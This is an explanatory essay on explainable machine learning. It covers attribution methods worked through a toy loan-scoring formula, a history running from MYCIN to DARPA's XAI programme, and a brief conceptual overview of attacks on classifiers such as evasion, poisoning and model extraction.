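# Explainable machine learning: what it was built for and how it came to be used in security

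## What an explanation of a model is

Explainable machine learning, or explainable AI (XAI), is the field that develops methods to show people why a trained model gives the outputs it gives. A model is a function whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have been set by training on many examples. A large neural network has so many parameters, and combines them in such non-linear ways, that even its makers cannot follow one decision by reading them. XAI methods give people something shorter to read: a score for each part of the input, a heat map over an image, a similar case with a different outcome, or a list of the training examples that mattered most. Engineers first wanted these methods for debugging. Security researchers now use them too, because an explanation can help an analyst spot an attack or an attacker plan one.

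The term has loose edges. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, use "explainability" for any technique that helps the users or developers of a model understand why it behaves as it does, which takes in a good deal. What the techniques compute is much more definite, and one small example is enough to follow nearly all of them. A lender scores loan applications by the formula

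score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1

and approves any application that scores 2 or more. One applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, in units of, say, ten thousand dollars. Her score is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, and the lender turns her down. She would like to know why.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

People can explain the predictions of short linear formulas, small decision trees and brief lists of if-then rules by reading the models directly. A model's size matters as much as its type. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight.

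A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model. Because it is separate from the model, it can misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. A readable model serves as its own explanation, so it cannot be unfaithful. The lender's formula needs no post-hoc explanation, but it is a useful example because we can check each method's explanation against it.

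Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model. In the lender's formula, for example, the weights 2 and −3 apply to every applicant. A local explanation covers one output for one input. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the reverse. Debt has the largest weight in the lender's formula, but if an applicant's debt is exactly typical, it does not distinguish her from a typical applicant.

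The word "typical" implies a point of comparison, which most local methods need. If the reference is an applicant with income 1 and debt 1, whose score is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, the rejected applicant scores 1 more. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its influence on one output. Many attribution methods amount to a rule for dividing this difference of 1 between income and debt.

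### Explanations from gradients

The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each input changes while the others stay fixed. The gradient of the lender's score is (2, −3) at every point. In a neural network the gradient varies from point to point. Back-propagation, which is also used to train the network, computes it at a given point in a single backward pass.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this comparison with a linear model, in which the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient at that image. The paper's saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient for each colour channel of a pixel, keeps the largest, and displays the results as a heat map. Applied to the loan, this method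 would give income a 2 and debt a 3. Because the absolute value removes the sign, the map would mark debt as the stronger influence without showing that it counts against her.

A bigger problem than the missing sign is that a gradient measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in a feature, not how much that feature contributed to the score. A common fix is to multiply the gradient by the input, which gives 6 for income and −6 for debt. These sum to 0, but her score is 1, because taking the gradient removes the constant in the formula.

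Gradient explanations work even worse where a function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

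Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, looks at the whole route from a reference point (they call it the baseline) to the input. One draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along that line, and multiplies each component of the average by the distance that feature travelled:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

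In the flat case, the slope is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1. For the loan, the average gradient is (2, −3). Income changes by 2 and debt by 1, so income receives 2 × 2 = 4 and debt receives −3 × 1 = −3. These sum to 1, the difference between her score and the reference score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and show that it holds in general. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calls approximate the integral.

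They also defend the method with axioms. If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. With a few more requirements, including equal credit for interchangeable features with equal values, the straight-line path is the only one that qualifies. This result is weaker than it sounds because each of these uniqueness proofs fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, observes. The axioms also don't determine the baseline. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, and the formula then gives zero to every pixel that is already black, no matter how much the model depends on that pixel being black.

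Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, is for convolutional networks, so the loan example is no help with it. Such a network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM works on the last of these layers, where the patterns are most like parts of objects but the grid still preserves their position. It takes the gradient of the score for a class c with respect to every cell of feature map k and averages over the cells, which gives that map one weight. Then it adds up the maps by weight and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

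$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here Z is the number of cells. If two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and shows up in the heat map. A cell with values 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because those probably belong to other classes in the picture. For the networks they used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. The heat map is blurry because this grid is stretched to the size of the photograph, but it does differ by class. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the matching animal.

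Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it passes down shares of the score in place of gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a quantity of "relevance" that each layer hands to the layer below, with the total unchanged at every step. Their basic rule splits a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one fed into it:

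$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where a is the activation of an input neuron and w the weight of its connection. On the loan this rule breaks. Income feeds in 6 and debt −6, the denominator is 0, and Bach and colleagues do say that the rule needs adapting for that case. Another rule they give for linear models splits the constant equally between the features and yields 6.5 and −5.5. A third version, which they base on a Taylor expansion, measures from a point where the score is zero. The reference applicant is such a point, and from there the answer is 4 and −3 again.

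But Bach and colleagues recommend a zero point close to the input, and the closest one to this applicant has an income of about 2.85 and a debt of about 2.23. Measured from that point, income gets 0.31 and debt gets 0.69. Debt now counts in her favour because she owes a little less than the debt at the zero point. All of these attributions add up to 1, so a correct total is not enough to make an attribution the right one. Bach and colleagues themselves define the method as a set of constraints that several solutions can satisfy.

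### Explanations from queries alone

The methods described so far require access to the inside of the model. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, calls such methods white-box. Black-box methods only submit inputs and observe outputs, so anyone with an account can use them, including an outside auditor. However, they need many more queries. According to Noppel, the popular LIME method makes about 2,000 by default. SmoothGrad, a relatively compute-intensive white-box method, runs the model about 50 times and averages the gradients of slightly noisy copies of the input.

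LIME is the work of Ribeiro and colleagues. It explains one output by fitting a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of the input:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches in an image.
2. Make many altered copies by switching parts off at random. In a text this means deleting words, in an image greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
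4. Weight each copy by its nearness to the original, with a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Fit a linear formula g with only a few terms that predicts the recorded outputs f from which parts were on, so as to minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². Here z is an altered copy, z′ its list of on and off parts, and π(z) its weight.

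The coefficients of g are the explanation. Since g imitates the original model, it is a surrogate model, but only near one input. In the loan example, switching a feature off means setting it to its reference value, and there are only four possible copies.

| Income | Debt | Score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (hers) | 2 (hers) | 1 | no |
| 3 (hers) | 1 (reference) | 4 | yes |
| 1 (reference) | 2 (hers) | −3 | no |
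| 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) | 0 | no |

A linear formula with a constant of 0, plus 4 for her income and −3 for her debt, fits all four scores perfectly, however the copies are weighted. If the lender returns only the decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the four results are 0, 1, 0 and 0, which no linear formula fits exactly. If all four copies count equally, the best fit gives income +½ and debt −½. If each feature switched off halves a copy's weight, the best fit gives income +⅓ and debt −⅔. The applicant and lender are the same, but the explanation changes because someone chose a narrower neighbourhood.

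The choice of parts also limits LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The presence or absence of patches cannot explain that label, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the features. One starts from the reference, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and notes how much the score moves at each step. Since the order can matter, one averages over all orders. Take the score column of the table. With income first, the score goes from 0 to 4 and then, when her debt comes in, down to 1, so the steps are +4 and −3. With debt first it goes from 0 to −3 and then up to 1, and the steps are the same. The Shapley values are therefore 4 for income and −3 for debt. In general, with F the set of features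 and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. For the decision column, the order does matter, because her income turns a no into a yes if it comes first but changes nothing if it comes second. Income therefore gets ½, and debt gets −½.

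Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these values together with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP. They show that all of these methods explain an output as a sum with one term per feature, and that only the Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The terms and a base value must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever the other features are, that feature's attribution must not fall. LIME with its usual weights can fail the first condition. For example, the equal-weight fit above predicts ¼ for the applicant when the model's output is 0. Lundberg and Lee derive different weights that make the same regression return the Shapley values, and call the method Kernel SHAP. It puts infinite weight on the copy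 with every feature on and the copy with every feature off, which forces the terms and base value to add up to the model's output. The number of subsets is 2 to the power of the number of features, which is far too many to try when there are many features, so in practice one samples them.

SHAP has no single reference applicant. A switched-off feature is one whose value is unknown, and the method averages over what it might be. For a linear model with independent features this comes down to weight × (value − average value), so if the average applicant has income 1 and debt 1, the answer is once more 4 and −3. (The formula as Lundberg and Lee print it gives the constant of the model, here 1, as the base value. The sum works only if the base value is the average score, here 0.)

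Independence is a large assumption, though. If debt always equals half of income plus ½ in the population, anyone who learns that this applicant's income is 3 also knows that her debt is 2, and vice versa. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Debt now counts in her favour, even though its weight is −3. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional expectations, as in this example, but offer independence as an assumption that simplifies the computation. Two people who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

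Their uniqueness theorem takes the treatment of missing features as given, so it does not settle this. It also does not settle the choice between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller number the whole way. Shapley values split the credit evenly, because neither number raises the minimum until the other has moved. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

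### Counterfactuals and influential examples

An applicant may have little use for the numbers 4 and −3. A counterfactual explanation instead gives her a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Bhatt and colleagues define it as the point c that minimises the distance d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x), where f is the decision. If her income had been 3.5, her score would have been 7 − 6 + 1 = 2, and the lender would have approved the loan.

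That is the nearest counterfactual only if income alone may change. Cutting her debt by a third of a unit is a smaller step that also brings the score to 2. Raising income to about 3.15 and lowering debt to about 1.77 is smaller still in straight-line distance. Which of these is "nearest" for her depends on whether it is easier to earn more or to repay, and the model contains no information about that. A search can also return a point that no real person could reach, so people usually restrict which features may change. The counterfactual also describes only the lender's formula. An income of 3.5 would change the decision even if it made her no more likely to repay.

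Influence functions look to the training data instead. They estimate how the model's error on one case would change if a given training example had counted for slightly more. In the formula that Bhatt and colleagues take from earlier work by Koh and Liang, the influence of training example z on case x is

$$I(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Its gradient here is taken with respect to the parameters θ, not the input. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change, and the sharper the curve, the less a single example can move them. Reading from the right, the gradient for the example z gives its effect on the parameters' training signal, H is used to convert this into a change in the parameters, and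 the first term converts that change into a change in the loss on x.

As a small example, suppose that training set only the constant in the lender's formula and that the loss is half the squared error, so H equals 1. Suppose also that the applicant's true score should have been 0, so the model's score is 1 too high for her, and that it is 2 too high for a past borrower in the training data. The influence is −1 × 2 = −2. Giving that borrower more weight would lower the constant and reduce the error on the applicant. With 1,000 training examples, deleting him would raise the loss on the applicant by about 0.002. In a real network, H has a row and a column for every parameter, so the calculation takes a great deal of computation.

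### The designer, the user and the adversary

Three parties see these explanations. The designer builds and trains the model, and wants to know whether it works for sound reasons. Designers worry about spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but are not sound reasons for it, such as a patient number that happens to track the diagnosis. The user acts on the model's output or is affected by it. In the loan example, the users are the loan officer, who may want the 4 and the −3 before overruling the system, and the applicant, who probably wants the counterfactual.

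An adversary wants to make the model fail or to extract something its owner wants to keep private. Security researchers describe the adversary with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They would use different threat models for an attacker who can only submit loan applications and one who can edit the lender's records.

Evasion is changing an input so that a model misclassifies it. Bhatt and colleagues remark that the search for such a change has the same formulation as the search for a counterfactual. The applicant follows an explanation if she earns 3.5, but evades the model if she merely types 3.5 into the form.

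Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker places in a model, often by poisoning, and activates with a chosen input pattern called the trigger. Noppel compares its effect to that of a spurious correlation, since in both cases the model relies on a feature with no causal bearing on the task. But the attacker creates the trigger on purpose and decides when it appears, so a backdoor can stay inactive through any amount of ordinary testing.

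Other attacks take information from the model without changing it. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by querying it. The lender's formula has three unknown numbers, so three well-chosen applications are enough to recover it if the lender returns the score. For larger models the copy is only approximate, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the original. In membership inference, an attacker finds out whether a given record was in a model's training data, which itself discloses private information if, for example, the data came from a clinic for one disease. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs private input or training data from what the model returns.

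Each of these attacks is possible against a model that gives no explanations. If a system also returns explanations, an attacker can learn from them and try to falsify them. An explanation-aware attack tries to control the explanation, for example by changing the model's decision while keeping the heat map the same.

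## Why explanations were wanted, from the 1970s to 2017

### Expert systems that displayed their rules

In the early 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN was an expert system. Its builders wrote down medical specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and the program learned nothing from data. When it asked the doctor a question, it needed the answer to apply one of these rules. Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule in the programming language LISP to help with debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work by members of the project, the group then noticed that showing the same rule in English would give a doctor part of the reason for the question.

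Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY, which a doctor could type several times in a row to climb from the current question to the main goal. He also added HOW, which went down the other branches of the reasoning. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three rules:

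1. If the patient is not a compromised host, he is not immunosuppressed.
2. If he is not immunosuppressed, he has not received corticosteroids.
3. If he has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and he is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

The numbers are certainty factors, which combine the likelihood of a cause with the importance of considering it. The doctor can work out from these rules that a "no" will remove one reason to suspect those three organisms. The explanation was faithful because MYCIN displayed the rules it was running.

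The group soon came to see doctors as the main audience. A 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at MIT, influenced them. His own group had written a program that diagnosed kidney failure well, but he argued that experts would need to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion to correct them. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, added that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Almost ten years after Gorry's essay, the MYCIN researchers surveyed 200 physicians and found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for such a system. The survey measured what doctors said they wanted and didn't test whether explanations would have improved their decisions.

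Looking back, the project's members gave five overlapping reasons for explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They defended persuasion on the ground that doctors are morally and legally responsible for treatment, so a doctor must understand a recommendation and may sometimes need convincing. But persuasion can conflict with debugging, because an explanation that convinces a sceptical doctor is a bad one if the doctor was right to doubt the recommendation.

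Clancey ran into a different problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, in a program called GUIDON. One rule was that doctors should not prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, so MYCIN could display the rule but not justify it. Clancey found that doctors, too, often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or explained it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not retracing steps they had consciously taken.

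The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. Within a rule, the author chose which condition to check first, often for a good medical reason that he never recorded. Between rules, MYCIN followed the rules' numbers. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason could be that somebody had typed in the alcoholism rule earlier. That explanation would be faithful but useless to a student. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought the label should have described them as the builders' representations of what three doctors knew.

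### The name XAI, in a military game

The name "explainable AI", abbreviated XAI, appears in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The paper describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game the US Army used to train captains. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat. When the player orders a platoon to clear a building, for example, the software splits the order into smaller tasks for squads, teams and single soldiers. As the software became more complex, it became harder to see how an order led to what the soldiers did. The developers worried that players would feel their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for their own mistakes.

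The explanation system kept a log of every shot, task and change of unit. After the mission the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose from five questions, which covered his platoon's mission, mission status, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The system answered by filling in a sentence template from the log. It could report that the platoon was securing the perimeter of a building before assaulting it, but it could not explain why securing the perimeter should come first. Clancey had found the same problem with the tetracycline rule two decades earlier.

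Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep the captain's attention on his platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Van Lent and colleagues report this and acknowledge that they lacked evidence that the feature helped anyone learn. In an Army evaluation, 60% of the soldiers rated the game's training value as high, but the results did not cover the explanations.

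### Faults that accuracy did not reveal

Debugging became the main argument for explanations once models learned from data. Nobody had written the rules of such a model, so developers had nobody to ask about them. They judged the model by its accuracy on test examples held back from training. This check doesn't reveal that a model relies on spurious correlations in the training examples if the test examples contain them too, because the model will still score well.

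The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses its data. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

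The team was also testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account of the episode, reports that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a real pattern in the data. Asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide which patients could go home would have sent away those who most needed hospital care.

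The team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, although nobody could look inside them to check. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as deleting the feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change its weight by hand.

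Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as easy to edit but more accurate. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, which computes the probability of death p from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each f with one input is a curve that a doctor can look at, such as risk against age. Each f with two inputs is a small heat map. The model adds up the values for a patient, and each extra point in the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. For a patient at a typical risk of 10%, one extra point raises the risk to about 23%.

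The dataset had 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, with 46 features for each patient. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also ran the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost, two of the methods they compared it with, combine too many small models for a person to read.

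| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without interactions | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M learned the asthma pattern again, but this time it was visible in the second graph. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s team had missed both of these patterns. Another graph had an odd shape because the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently considered those rates normal and recorded them as 0, which was the value for 91% of the patients.

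This is good evidence that accurate models can hide dangerous faults and that a readable model helps people find them. It is weaker evidence for post-hoc explanations, since nobody used one here. Fixing a fault is also harder than finding it. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it as a positive risk, but she can't learn from the data how large the risk would be without intensive care.

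In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested post-hoc explanations on a deliberately flawed model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the model, saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, and answered again.

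| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment was an easy test. The fault was a single patch of background that people recognise at once, and LIME can display exactly that kind of fault. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Twelve students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanations, and a second look alone might have raised that number somewhat.

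In a more realistic test from the same paper, a classifier sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages. Of the messages containing that word, 99% were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject, and its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many such words, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the worse classifier. Most of the online workers who compared explanations from the two picked the better one. In a further experiment, workers with no training in machine learning improved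 the worse classifier by marking words for deletion, which took about 11 minutes over three rounds.

In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues found a fault in an image classifier that nobody had planted. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation to an older type of classifier that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. It recognised horses about as well as a deep network did on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. But on many horse pictures, the heat map highlighted a line of text in the corner that identified the source of the photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues later reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019) that about a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it labelled a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

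Finding such a fault by eye takes luck, because somebody has to open the right heat maps. The 2019 paper therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps into groups:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, which gives a graph.
4. Write the graph as a matrix called the Laplacian, with each map's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two maps are linked, and compute its eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues near zero indicates the number of groups.
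5. Look at a few maps from each group.

Suppose there are four heat maps, A to D, with links only between A and B and between C and D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups have some links between them, so analysts look for several small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

For the horse classifier, the method found four groups of heat maps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A person still has to decide that hurdles are a questionable reason for the classification and a source tag is a bad one. Like LIME, the method also works only if the fault can be located in the picture.

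These cases show that explanations can reveal a fault when the person looking at them already knows what a sound reason would be. The cases convinced many researchers that explanations were useful for debugging, and from 2018 others tested that claim more strictly.

### Early demand from security

Security researchers had already encountered the same problem. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions, although academics had published many systems for doing so. Most of these systems were anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic deviates from it. Operators mostly relied on tools that search for known attacks.

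Part of the trouble was that even a low error rate creates a lot of work. If a network has a million connections a day and a detector raises a false alarm on one in a thousand, somebody has to look into 1,000 false alarms a day. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between the detector's output and what an operator needs. The detector flags unusual traffic, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack or, say, a new backup server, and has to decide what to do about it. They urged researchers to work out why a detector succeeds or fails, as well as measuring its accuracy. They also wanted a clear threat model, because how much evasion matters depends on who is likely to attack.

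In security, explanations let the developer of a detector check whether it had learned something about attacks or only quirks of its dataset, as the horse classifier had. They also let analysts deal with alarms faster.

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed *Drebin*, a detector of malicious Android apps, with the analyst in mind. It extracts features from an app without running it, including the permissions it requests, the sensitive functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. There are about 545,000 possible features, each present or absent. Drebin adds up the learned weights of those that are present and flags the app if the total exceeds a threshold. This is the same kind of model as the lender's formula, so each present feature's weight is exactly its contribution to the score. Drebin describes the features with the largest weights in sentences, for instance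 that the app can send text messages.

In a test on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps, Drebin detected 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless apps. For a family of malware that secretly sends messages to premium-rate numbers, the features with the highest weights concerned text messages, which suggests that the detector had learned something real about that family. But a weight measures how much a feature helps separate harmless from malicious apps in the training data, and many harmless apps send messages too. An analyst who reads Drebin's explanation knows why it flagged the app but still has to find out whether the app is malicious.

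### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, turned these scattered efforts into a large field. It drew up its XAI programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and started work in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN four decades earlier, lists his contributions to the twelfth team in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

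The programme was for the user of a system, not its designer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an update by the programme's manager, lists six questions that such a user has: why the system did what it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two concern a single decision. The others require the user to predict how the system will behave in new situations, which is hard to do from a heat map over one image.

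The programme had two military problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst gets recommendations from software that searches large collections of images, video and text. The software raises many false alarms, and the analyst must decide what to report and what to pursue. In autonomy, an operator sends drones or other autonomous systems on a series of missions, then reviews an explanation of what they did before deciding which tasks to give them next. The analyst is in a similar position to Sommer and Paxson's network operator, but the programme did not set out to stop attacks on the models themselves.

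Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, insisted that one can judge an explanation only by its effect on people. The programme's measures were:

- whether users found the explanation clear and useful
- whether they understood the system well enough to predict what it would do
- whether they did their task better
- whether they trusted the system when it deserved trust and doubted it when it didn't

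Gunning's slides also list finding and correcting errors, which was Shortliffe's original reason for displaying a rule, but only as optional "extra credit".

The experiments were to compare four conditions: the explainable system with no explanations, with partial explanations and with full explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. The fourth condition matters because without it a team could build a weak explainable system and show only that explanations improved it.

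DARPA assumed that models people can understand usually perform worse. Gunning and Aha plot learning methods on a graph in which deep learning performs best and is the hardest to explain, while decision trees perform worst and are the easiest to explain. They call the graph notional, meaning that it is not based on measurements. The pneumonia results do not fit it very well. The GA2M, which people can read, had the highest AUC of the models in the table. The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression on the same data by only about 0.02, which puts them roughly level with the GA2M. However, medical records with 46 named features suit readable models, and nobody had a comparable model for photographs.

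The programme ended in 2021, and its managers gave it a mixed assessment. They had evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its accuracy, apparently because the explanations act as extra supervision, but they did not claim that this always happens. The teams also produced a public software toolkit. The psychology team was supposed to deliver a computational model of how people understand explanations, but this proved too difficult, and the team delivered descriptive models instead. The managers also dropped the plan to test every system on common problems because they saw more value in variety, so nobody could rank the methods against one another.

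The programme ran many user studies, with about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised and 10,800 working on their own, for example through an online labour market. The evaluators created a scoring system to rate the design of these studies, but it did not measure how well the explanations worked. After four years the managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that measuring the effect of an explanation was still an open problem. One Berkeley team found that letting users give a system advice increased their trust in it beyond the effect of explanations. Because the programme aimed for *appropriate* trust, this increase was an improvement only if the system deserved it.

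Security was a small part of the work by then. The psychology team wanted users to explore how others can fool deep networks, and one project built an interactive tool for inspecting poisoned training data.

### Were these goals one goal?

While DARPA was choosing its teams, some researchers began to doubt that the field had a clear goal. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers called models interpretable without defining the word and gave quite different reasons for wanting interpretability. He discussed the reasons one at a time.

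If trusting a model means being confident that it is accurate, a good test score is enough and no explanation is needed. Trust might instead mean knowing which cases the model gets wrong. For example, a hospital could reasonably hand decisions to a model that fails only where doctors also fail. But the hospital could check for that pattern of errors without an explanation too.

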